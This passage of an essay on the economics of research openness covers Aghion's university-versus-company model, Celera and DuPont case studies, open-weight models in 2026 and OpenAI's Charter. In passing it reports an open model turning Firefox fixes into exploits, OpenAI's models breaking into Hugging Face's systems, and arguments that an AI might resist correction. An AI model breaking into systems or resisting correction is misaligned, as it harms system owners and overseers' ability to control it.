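Aghion and colleagues turned this last disagreement into a model. It doesn't depend on knowledge leaking, because they assume a company can buy full rights to an idea at any point. In the model, scientists like to choose their own work and will accept less pay to do so. The economist Scott Stern had compared job offers made to the same biology PhDs and found a difference of roughly 20% to 30% of salary.

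In the model, an idea earns nothing unless it passes through a series of stages and becomes a product. At each stage, a scientist can do the practical work that might move the idea forward, or something else that she might find more interesting. She learns which she prefers only after seeing the problem. A university lets her choose, while a company makes her do the practical work and has to pay her more because she might dislike it.

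Let *R* be the university salary, *α* the chance that the researcher prefers the practical work, *z* the extra pay she would need to do work she dislikes, *p* the chance that practical work succeeds, and *X* the value of succeeding at this stage. The university's expected gain is *αpX − R*. The company's is *pX − R − (1 − α)z*, because it always gets the practical work but must pay her extra for the chance that she dislikes it. The difference is *(1 − α)(pX − z)*, so the company does better whenever *pX* is greater than *z*.

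Suppose she would earn $100,000 at a university, has an 80% chance of liking the practical work, and would need an extra $500,000 to do work she dislikes. Suppose also that the work has a 50% chance of succeeding. The company must then pay her $200,000.

| Value of succeeding at this stage | Company's expected gain | University's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $4.8 million | $3.9 million |
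| $1 million | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| $300,000 | A loss of $50,000 | $20,000 |

Success is worth more as an idea gets closer to market, so research should move from universities to companies and never back. The handover should happen earlier when the final product is worth more or when scientists object less to being told what to work on. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug worth $10 billion that must pass ten stages. At the last stage, salaries matter little compared with having everyone work on the drug. At the first stage, if the chance of passing the other nine is one in a thousand, success is worth only about $10 million, and cheaper scientists who choose their own projects are a much better option.

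Companies may also take over research too soon. In an eight-stage example, the best plan leaves the first three stages to universities and gives the idea a 7.8% chance of reaching the market. If a company buys the idea after one stage, as soon as it can make any profit, the chance falls to 4.4%, because the company hires only about two of its more expensive scientists for the second stage. The example overstates the case for universities because it sets academic wages at zero. In another version, a company that owns an idea may put all its scientists on a nearly finished product and ignore a more basic project that would be worth more if done at university salaries.

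In this model, a university's advantage comes from the freedom of its researchers. Non-profit status matters because administrators who can't profit from directing scientists are more likely to keep a promise to leave them alone. The lack of an owner to watch the managers, which looked like a defect above, makes that promise believable. But a non-profit that assigns most of its staff to one large AI model has given up much of this advantage.

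Aghion and colleagues leave equipment out of their model, and including it weakens the case for universities. Suppose that each researcher also needs compute, and that the employer pays for it whatever she decides to do. With the salaries above, a university can afford to start earlier than a company only if compute costs less than $300,000 per researcher. At $1 million, the university breaks even when success is worth $2.75 million and the company when it is worth $2.4 million, because the university pays for the machines even when she uses them for something else. Few employers would let each researcher decide how to use 2.1 million chip-hours, the amount OpenAI used to train the larger gpt-oss model. The model therefore favours free research on new ideas that need little compute, and a directed organisation for large training runs. It leaves out harm to outsiders, so it can't be used to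 decide whether that organisation should be a company.

### Genes that a company sequenced first

Genetics provides two good tests of how much private control of knowledge slows other people's work. The first comes from the race to sequence the human genome, that is, to read the order of the chemical letters in human DNA.

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990. From 1996, its laboratories had to post their sequences on an open website within 24 hours. Celera, a company led by the scientist Craig Venter, formed in 1998 to sequence the whole genome in three years. It published a draft in February 2001 and stopped there. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

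In between, Celera controlled the genes that only it had sequenced. Anyone could look at its data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research, but a company that wanted to sell something based on them had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the database, although they knew it would all be free by 2003. Venter explained that they "didn't want to wait for it".

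Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed 27,882 genes, including 1,682 on which Celera had held intellectual property rights for up to two years. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene on its links to human traits or diseases, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

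Celera's control explains only part of these gaps, because the public project had deliberately targeted medically important genes, such as the one for Huntington's disease, which left Celera with less promising ones. Williams dealt with this in three ways. She controlled for the number of papers on each gene before anyone had sequenced it, which lowered the estimated effect to 20% to 30%. She also tracked individual genes over time and found that papers on them increased after Celera's control ended. Finally, she compared 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with 635 that it sequenced in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene didn't predict which group it fell into, so the extra year of Celera's control was close to random. Scientists soon published as much each year on the later group as on the earlier one, but their knowledge of those genes lagged through the end of her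 data, which is consistent with a lost year of research.

It is a little surprising that licences didn't prevent this, since both sides gain if a useful test reaches the market. Williams suggests that bargaining fails because a drug company that develops a test first and negotiates afterwards has already spent its money, so Celera can demand most of the profit. The company may foresee this and never start. Agreeing terms beforehand would solve the problem, but that is hard when Celera doesn't know the other company's costs. By one count, companies settled only 23% of licences in chemicals and pharmaceuticals in advance.

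Williams doesn't claim that the world would have been better off without Celera. After the company appeared, the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers gave Celera the credit. If they were right, the company sped up the sequencing of the whole genome while slowing work on 6% of the genes. Williams suggests that a lump-sum reward might have kept the speed without the restrictions. For instance, governments could have bought Celera's rights and put the genes in the public domain.

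### Mice that DuPont controlled

The second test is a closer match for AI models because it concerns tools. Biologists use mice with altered genes to study disease. The chemical company DuPont held a patent on Cre-lox, a method of switching a gene on or off in one kind of tissue, and had a licence to Harvard's patent on the Oncomouse, a mouse prone to cancer. DuPont demanded that even academics accept strict terms and give it a share of the income from later discoveries.

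The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, negotiated two agreements with DuPont that eased access to the mice. NIH's *Memorandum of understanding between DuPont Pharmaceuticals Company and Public Health Service* (1998) took effect on 1 July of that year, and a similar agreement on the Oncomouse followed in 1999. Scientists at non-profit institutions could then get both kinds of mice under a simple licence from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier. DuPont kept its commercial rights, and NIH's announcement of the second agreement, *OncoMouse® Agreement*, stresses that the deal would not stop the company from earning "appropriate value" from commercial uses.

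In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Murray, Aghion and colleagues compared papers that introduced these mice with papers that introduced other research mice, whose availability hadn't changed. They used citations because scientists who use a particular mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it. The sample had 2,171 papers and about 432,000 later citations, but only 28 of the papers concerned Cre-lox mice and 102 concerned Oncomice. Aghion's lecture slides, *Économie de la science* (2016), give estimates of how citations of the affected papers changed relative to the rest.

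| Citations per year after access became easier | Change |
|---|---|
| All citations of the affected papers | +30% |
| Cre-lox papers only | +47% |
| Oncomouse papers only | +27% |
| By senior authors new to that mouse | +38% |
| By senior authors who had cited it before | +14%, which may be chance |
| In papers with keywords new to that mouse | +26% |
| In papers with only familiar keywords | −7%, which may be chance |

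Most of the growth came from newcomers and new subjects. When the researchers allowed for the possibility that the affected mice were already becoming more popular, the immediate jump shrank to about 15%, followed by growth about 5% a year faster than before. The effect on companies was much weaker. The same team's earlier paper, *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (2010), found no visible change in private patenting around Cre-lox, though the agreements were never meant for companies.

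Free access could discourage people from making new tools, but Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice. This is reassuring about academics, who made many of the mice, but less so about DuPont, which had already developed Cre-lox when the terms changed. The study doesn't show whether a company would have invested in the method if it had expected NIH to negotiate looser licence terms.

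### From genes to AI models

The finding that probably carries over to AI is that cheap access to a research tool brings in new people, who use it for new things. A downloadable model can play the same role as the mouse, because researchers can alter and study it without asking the developer. The genome study also shows that delaying open access does harm even when everyone knows the delay will end. If anything, AI companies restrict access more than Celera did, since Celera let people see its data, and no public project is due to reproduce the companies' models by a fixed date.

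Sequencing the genome was a finite task, and once the public project finished it, the results were free for good. Frontier AI development has no such end. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute used to train the leading models doubled every five or six months between 2010 and 2024. At that rate it grows 16- to 28-fold in two years, the length of time Celera held its genes. A non-profit that matched the leading companies once would soon need many times as much money to do it again. Governments paid for the Human Genome Project, but OpenAI could not count on government funding.

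AI research results cost more to use than genetic ones, since anyone with a computer can look up a gene, while a large model needs expensive chips. Both genetic studies also count every extra paper or test as a gain. Some of the extra uses of an open AI model will be harmful, so a 30% increase in activity would be harder to interpret.

Celera's effect on the public project is also a warning for OpenAI's founders. Competition from Celera brought the genome forward by two years, which was good for medicine. If a new AI laboratory likewise makes the others hurry, that helps only if faster AI development is better, and in 2015 the founders feared that it was worse.

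### A current case against profit-seeking ownership

Some researchers want to go much further than funding a non-profit competitor. O'Neill and colleagues argue that advanced AI is more dangerous in an economy that aims for endless growth, because competition, profit and speed pull developers away from safety. They belong to the "post-growth" school of economics, which wants rich countries to pursue wellbeing within environmental limits instead of higher output. They would treat AI as a commons, a resource that people own and govern together, and cap the resources it uses. They would also favour AI tools that people direct over systems that act by themselves.

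Some of this is plausible whatever one's view of growth. A company in a race has a reason to test less, and contract failure helps explain why its customers may not notice. The caps on resources would also work no matter who owned the laboratories, because they limit the total used.

The argument is weaker when it is about AI systems rather than companies. O'Neill and colleagues write that developing human-level AI in a growth economy would mean "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". But developers train models to produce answers and actions that score well, and a model doesn't automatically acquire its developer's goal of growth. O'Neill and colleagues also cite a survey in which 38% of computer scientists put the chance of catastrophic outcomes such as human extinction at 10% or more, which is a reason to worry about AI whoever owns it.

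Removing profit would not end the race to build advanced AI. Governments compete for military and economic advantage, and OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to get there first even though they had no shareholders to satisfy. A commons would also need a way to share computers. Any number of people can use the same published method at once, but two groups can't train different models on the same chips at the same time, so somebody has to decide who gets the chips and who pays for the electricity.

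## Open publication as a way to spread power

Any number of people can use a published method at once, and OpenAI's founders relied on this. On launch day Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone", in an interview that Alexander quotes. People who built on OpenAI's work would not have to share what they made.

Publishing could weaken a dominant company most directly by making it cheaper to compete. Suppose a laboratory spends $50 million on experiments, most of which fail, before it finds a good way to train a model, and then needs $5 million to train one. A newcomer who has to rediscover the method needs about $55 million, while one who can read about it needs $5 million. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-2 in a paper in February 2019 but held back the full model. By August, two young computer scientists from Brown University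 had built their own version of the same size with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Open publication also lets outsiders check the work. The Oxford philosopher Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, thinks this may matter most for safety, because developers find out quickly if their system performs badly but can fool themselves for a long time about whether it is safe.

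A leading developer that publishes its research loses its advantage in knowledge. Bostrom expects that if every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences between them will come mainly from compute and data. The largest companies have the most of both, so publication removes only the part of their lead that comes from ideas.

### A careless builder with the same plans

Alexander's main objection was that a careless builder can download a careful builder's work and finish first. He also thought that when the founders discussed who would "use" AI, they assumed people could control it. Programs often do what their makers typed rather than what they meant. Google Maps still occasionally directed drivers off cliffs after years of work by very good engineers. Google could correct the map, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist correction, so they would have to find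 its faults beforehand through slow testing.

On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded his colleagues an email from someone who recommended Alexander's essay and called OpenAI's approach "very dangerous". Sutskever answered within the hour, accepting the argument if AI took off suddenly and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one. Publishing everything would then help someone unscrupulous who had an "overwhelming amount of hardware", he wrote, so "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He added that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

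Three weeks earlier, Altman had described something quite different to Levy. If OpenAI keeps the knowledge and promises to share the benefits, everyone has to trust it, which they wouldn't need to do if they had the knowledge themselves. Sutskever still thought that sharing everything was right for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI quoted this email in 2024 as proof that its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (artificial general intelligence), but the quotation in the body of its post stops just before the words about recruitment.

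The public heard a milder version. In March 2016 Brockman got Musk's approval to tell *Wired*'s fact-checker that OpenAI would give away its research in the short term, might later delay sharing a dangerous technology, and would always give away the benefits.

The danger Sutskever describes is limited to people who can afford a great deal of hardware. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Alexander, the Wisconsin computer scientist Hibbard (2016) similarly expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing. He wanted public opinion to turn against large secret projects, which he considered the greater danger. If he was right about the computing, a published paper doesn't help a careless hobbyist much.

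Releasing a model's weights is riskier than releasing a paper, because whoever downloads them skips the expensive training. In October 2026 Epoch AI, the research group behind *Open-weight models*, reported a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The test used security fixes for Firefox that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A fix shows where the flaw is, and the model turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

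Defenders use the same models. When hackers attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, it asked leading closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then defended itself with one of the GLM models, according to *企業が使うAIモデル* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT that summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. This gives some support to Altman's view that many well-meaning users can contain the bad ones. But the Firefox attacks would work in the days before users got the update, and an equally good model would not protect them during that time.

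### Helping the richest rival for free

The second objection came from inside OpenAI's circle. On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had left to run AI at Tesla, sent Musk an email that was mostly about how to fund a laboratory that could compete with Google. He argued that a laboratory that works in the open but can't seriously compete may be "making things worse", because a company like Google can easily copy any advance and use it at scale. There was some evidence for this, as Sutskever had told Musk six months earlier that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms in its work on simulated parkour.

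Suppose a small laboratory has 1,000 chips and a rich one has 100,000, and somebody finds a method that doubles what each chip can do.

| Who finds the method | What they do with it | The rich laboratory's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 100 to 1 |
| The small laboratory | Keeps it secret | 50 to 1 |
| The small laboratory | Publishes it | 100 to 1 |
| The rich laboratory | Keeps it secret | 200 to 1 |
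| The rich laboratory | Publishes it | 100 to 1 |

Publishing therefore helps whoever didn't make the discovery. When the leader publishes, its rivals catch up a little, and when a weak rival publishes, it gives up its one advantage. Other universities and start-ups gain in both cases. Karpathy's argument is a good one against publishing as a way for OpenAI to beat Google, but it is weaker if the aim is to help everybody else.

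Karpathy weakened his argument that open research helped Google by writing that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that advances in them are "inert without the scale". If so, OpenAI's publications gave Google little. Information also flowed from Google to OpenAI. Karpathy told Musk the same day that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. GPT-2 used the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. OpenAI's rise, which built on the dominant company's publications, is probably the best evidence that publication spreads power.

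Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a small, open laboratory can also hire people that a secretive one can't. Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason for openness in 2016.

### Good early, dangerous late

Bostrom thinks the right amount of openness depends on how close advanced AI is. In the short run, he thinks almost any openness is good because it spreads existing techniques to more people at almost no cost. In 2016, though, he expected the effect to be small, since companies already published so much. Over a longer period, forcing companies to be open might reduce what they spend on research, which is Arrow's trade-off. A single laboratory that chose openness out of generosity would probably still speed up the field.

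He expects openness to do harm near the end of the race. Suppose the developers of the most advanced AI need six months to build and test a way of controlling it, and can start only once the rest of the system works. A nine-month lead gives them time for this, but with a two-month lead they must either skip the work or let someone else get there first. They face the same choice if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Sharing algorithms and code shortens the lead and brings more developers near the front, which makes it more likely that at least one of them will go ahead without safeguards. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that OpenAI, by sharing its results, made it easier to create more competitors, some of them perhaps less interested in safety than DeepMind was.

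On the other side, Bostrom expects closer competition to make it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But openness also improves a small team's chances of winning the race, which he illustrates with a model he admits is unrealistically simple. Suppose building the AI takes *k* separate ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. In *y* years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) and all *k* with probability *p^k*. A team of *n* people who share everything finds a given idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*) and all *k* with probability *q^k*. With *ry* = 0.1 and a team of ten, the chances are as follows.

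| Ideas needed | Lone researcher | Team of ten | Team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 7 times |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | 290 times |
| 5 | 0.0008% | 10% | 13,000 times |

If everybody works in secret, the big team's advantage becomes very large as the number of ideas grows. If everybody publishes, every team has the earlier ideas, and the winner is whoever adds the last one, as in the first row. Openness therefore removes much of the big team's advantage when ideas are scarce, and Bostrom concludes that it could make a small group more likely to end up in control. When hardware is scarce, openness favours those who already have money and computing power. In 2016 he could not tell which shortage would hold developers back, but the growth in training compute since then suggests that hardware has mattered a great deal.

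He also doubted the founders' hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. Laboratories that share code will tend to build similar systems, which may all have the same flaw. He noted that having many competing humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them.

A laboratory might start open and close later, as Sutskever proposed. Bostrom sees some sense in this, since most of what a laboratory publishes early would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. But then openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share advanced AI. People who know that a laboratory can stop publishing when its work becomes valuable have no more reason to feel reassured than if it had been secretive from the start. I think this is the most damaging point for the founders' plan, because openness was meant in large part to reassure people.

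Laboratories can also be open about some things and closed about others. Bostrom favours sharing safety techniques and goals, but is less sure about sharing information on how capable the systems are, since it helps society prepare but may also make rivals hurry. OpenAI tried selective openness in November 2026, when it published how well its models predict text they haven't seen, a rough measure of progress in the first stage of training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the figures would help competitors but thought the need for shared safety standards was more urgent. OpenAI's post, discussed by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives figures but no methods.

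### What OpenAI shared, and why

In its first years, OpenAI published much as its founders had promised. In April 2016 it released Gym, a free set of simulated tasks on which researchers could compare learning algorithms, and it regularly published papers and code after that. In its April 2018 Charter, it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing.

| Release | What outsiders got | What OpenAI kept | Reasons it gave |
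|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | A paper and a small version | The full model, data and training code | People might mass-produce fake or abusive text |
| GPT-2, November 2019 | The full model | The data | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | A paper and paid access | The model | Income for research; few could run so large a model; misuse would be easier to stop |
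| GPT-4, March 2023 | Paid access and a report on its performance | The model, its size, data and training method | Competition and safety |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Two models' weights | The data | Smaller organisations could use and adapt them; its tests found the risk acceptable |

OpenAI had no product to protect when it withheld GPT-2, so its stated fear of misuse is easy to believe. The staged release was also a fair experiment, in which OpenAI put out larger versions over nine months and looked for harm before releasing the full model. It is hard to say how much OpenAI learned, because other people could build a copy in the meantime.

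From GPT-3 on, OpenAI had both safety and financial reasons to keep its models private, so outsiders cannot tell how much each counted. With GPT-4, it openly named competition as a reason for secrecy. Sutskever's 2016 email can be used to justify all this, since he had expected OpenAI to share less as models improved. But he was worried about an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware, and the 2016 plan did not include keeping training methods from commercial rivals.

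The gpt-oss models partly reversed the trend. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek-R1 had shaken the industry, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. Before releasing the weights in August, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it stayed below its own threshold for high risk. It also found that other open models were nearly as capable in biology. Two days after the release, it launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed product. OpenAI thus released roughly what others had already made available, which adds little risk but doesn't reduce its lead.

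By July 2026 OpenAI was publicly defending open models. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3, the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and @IT reports that OpenAI and Google signed it a day late. By the end of that week 235 companies had signed.

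### Open-weight models at the end of 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of many tests and counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind. Since 2024 the gap on the day of release has mostly been between two and six months.

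Other methods give similar or somewhat larger figures. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, but by six to seven months in hacking ability. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. The difference is probably due to developers tuning their models to tests they know. Laboratories also have unreleased models, so the true gap is larger than any of these figures.

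Amazon (2026) published scores that show the same thing, as percentages of tasks passed. DeepSWE tests coding, Terminal-Bench Science tests scientific work done by computer, and the last column is a private set of tasks from Amazon's own software work.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
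| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Open | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | Open | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral, France) | Open | 59.1 | 3.1 | 39.4 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo beat both closed models on the first test, but all three open models lost badly on the other two. Amazon had an interest in a good result for Ergo, especially on tasks from its own business, but that can't explain why closed competitors did so much better there.

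The gap may widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of up to nine months for Chinese models, because the United States is limiting their makers' access to chips and American companies are making it harder to train on American models' answers. Even so, a gap of three to six months is close to Bostrom's example. If a leading company paused for six months to work on safety, anybody could download a model about as good as its public one by the end of the pause.

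Almost all these developers are companies. Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, make most of the strongest models. The American and European companies include Amazon, Nvidia and Mistral. The Allen Institute for AI is a rare non-profit among the notable developers in Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025), and its fully open models are weaker. Non-profit status is neither necessary nor sufficient for openness, since Moonshot gives away Kimi as a private company and OpenAI withheld GPT-2 when it was a charity.

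Companies have several reasons to give away something expensive. Bostrom mentions a mining company that invents a better way of digging and profits even if everyone copies it, because the method makes the company's own ore worth digging. RedMonk, as summarised by @IT, finds the same logic in AI. Nvidia gives away models and sells chips, IBM sells consulting, and Alibaba and Google use their models to attract cloud customers. A Chinese state fund of about $8 billion supports several developers.

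A company that gives its models away for business reasons may later stop. Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and K3, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest open model. Meta built its reputation for openness on the Llama models but kept Muse Spark closed, although Amazon's comparison includes an open version. RedMonk finds that developers are waiting longer to release a model's weights after announcing it, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety checks. Bostrom's doubt about reversible openness applies to these companies as much as to OpenAI.

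### Free weights and expensive chips

In 2023 David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that open AI does little to spread power. They accepted that it makes systems easier to inspect, reuse and adapt, but said that a few large companies still control the compute, data, skilled labour and standard software tools. These companies profit when others build on their free models, and they can use talk of openness to fend off regulation.

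Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, describes models like Kimi K3 as open but not runnable by most of the people who have them. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In its report, Mozilla put the best open model that fits on one server 10 points behind the leading model on a common index, and the best that fits on a single chip 23 points behind. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2020, when it said that only larger companies could benefit from having a model of GPT-3's size.

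People who think open weights do spread power, including Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani in a 2024 paper, put more emphasis on who sets the rules. Hugging Face could defend itself with GLM because Z.ai could not stop it from using the model. A customer who dislikes one cloud company's prices or terms can run the same model on another's, or on rented chips, and the developer can't withdraw it. Most users don't need to own the hardware to benefit from this.

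Falling prices are the best evidence for advocates of open publication. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (2026) cites Mozilla research showing that a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 cost about $20 three years ago and about $0.40 now. Mozilla attributes much of the fall to Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek, which forced other companies to cut their prices. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and better chips and algorithms would have lowered prices anyway, so the share due to openness is uncertain, though unlikely to be zero.

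Cheaper AI has not yet reduced the leading companies' share of revenue. In August 2026, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to hundreds of models, had open weights. Yet in an earlier count, from May to September 2025, closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models there. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, explains that the price of a task collapses once an open model can do it, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable that customers will pay for.

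Openness therefore most benefits people who use abilities that are no longer the newest, and it hurts companies whose only product is a model that others have matched. Owners of chips and data centres do well whether models are open or closed, because even a free model needs hardware to run on. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimised Ergo for the chips it designs itself. TechCrunch was unsure how easily customers could run the model on their own machines at first. Anyone can download it for free, but the easiest place to use it may well be Amazon's cloud.

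## A new laboratory as a rival to the largest companies

Free models trail the best closed ones by months, so publication alone leaves the newest abilities with whoever can afford to build them. OpenAI's founders also hoped to limit Google's power more directly, by creating a laboratory strong enough to compete with it. Musk later described this role as a "counterweight". Such a laboratory need not be a charity or publish its research, since a secretive company could compete with Google just as well.

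### What a counterweight can do

People who dislike the leading company's prices or rules can turn to a rival, even one that is a year behind. A close rival is a stronger check, because the leader can no longer count on being the only one with the most powerful systems. Brockman suggested in March 2016 that many AI agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep a bad actor in check, but a new laboratory adds at most one near-equal.

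Musk doubted that OpenAI could compete with Google. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The next day he wrote that Tesla, his car company, was the only path with any hope of competing, and that even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight. In December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google at zero unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. That month Altman told Musk he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, so the laboratory meant to offset Google had been running at least some of its work on Google's machines.

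Musk was wrong that Tesla was the only path. OpenAI caught up with Google without it, though only after it took on investors.

### Why a rival may make everyone less careful

Suppose two laboratories are about to launch competing products in a market worth $20 billion, and each can either spend six months on safety tests or skip them. If they make the same choice, they split the market. If only one skips the tests, it launches first and takes $16 billion. Accidents cost a laboratory that skips the tests $3 billion on average.

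| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets $10 billion, B gets $10 billion | A gets $4 billion, B gets $13 billion |
| **A skips the tests** | A gets $13 billion, B gets $4 billion | A gets $7 billion, B gets $7 billion |

Each laboratory earns $3 billion more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them and both earn less than if they had tested. A laboratory with no rival would get the whole $20 billion either way, so it would run the tests. These figures exclude the harm an accident would do to everyone else.

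Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, Axios applied the term to the AI industry in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The article quoted Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

More rivals make it less likely that all of them will keep to their safeguards. If each laboratory has a 90% chance of doing so, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two laboratories, 59% with five and 35% with ten.

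Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now runs its competitor Anthropic, offers a reply in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and the others have to compete with it on safety. In the example, customers would pay more for a tested product, and both laboratories would test if skipping the tests meant losing $7 billion of sales. But customers can't easily see how well a laboratory tests. In the same essay, Amodei grants that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he now thinks the industry must slow down.

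In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A careful company can lower the risk from its own models, but it can't do much about its least careful competitors and may be making them hurry.

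Competition hasn't ruled out caution altogether, though it took a serious accident to prompt it at OpenAI. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

### The promise to step aside

In the long-term safety section of its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of work on AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but OpenAI would settle the details case by case.

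If laboratory B in the example made this promise and A believed it, A could run its tests and get the whole $20 billion, because B would stand down. If A skipped the tests, B would keep competing and A would get at most $13 billion. The promise would make caution more profitable for whichever laboratory was ahead. But A might not believe it, because keeping it would cost B everything it could have earned.

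The promise is hard to reconcile with the idea of OpenAI as a counterweight. A counterweight has to stay independent, above all when the leader is about to win, but that is when the Charter would have OpenAI join the leader. The founders wanted nobody to control AGI alone, but they had evidently decided that a race at the very end was the worse danger. The Charter also requires OpenAI to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating safety would not be enough, so OpenAI had to compete at full speed until it joined the leader.

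OpenAI would largely decide for itself whether that moment has come. It would have to judge a competitor's values and estimate how close the competitor is to AGI, even though competitors keep much of their work secret. Because the promise applies only if the other project is ahead, an optimistic view of its own progress would be enough to release OpenAI from it.

Enforcement is weaker still, because the Charter is a public statement and the project that OpenAI was supposed to help is not a party to it. Nor can anyone sue on behalf of humanity, to which the Charter says OpenAI owes its "primary fiduciary duty". A draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk in March 2019 described some legal support for the promise. It said that OpenAI was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors got nothing, and that investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter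 ahead of their financial stake. Such agreements protect directors from angry investors if they keep the promise, but don't force them to keep it. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its board decides how to weigh the public's interests against the shareholders', according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*.

Antitrust law is a further obstacle. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that it might prevent laboratories from agreeing to a joint pause. A company is free to stop competing on its own, but the Charter provides for agreements with the other project, and antitrust authorities look for the kind of agreement that takes one of the largest competitors out of the market.

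OpenAI has never invoked the clause. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited it as a reason to trust the company, but in April 2026 *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) left it out. Altman expects "periods" in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going on. The laboratories would then wait together, whereas under the Charter only OpenAI would give way. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reported the omission as the end of the promise. However, OpenAI had not formally withdrawn it, since the 2018 Charter was still on its website in June.

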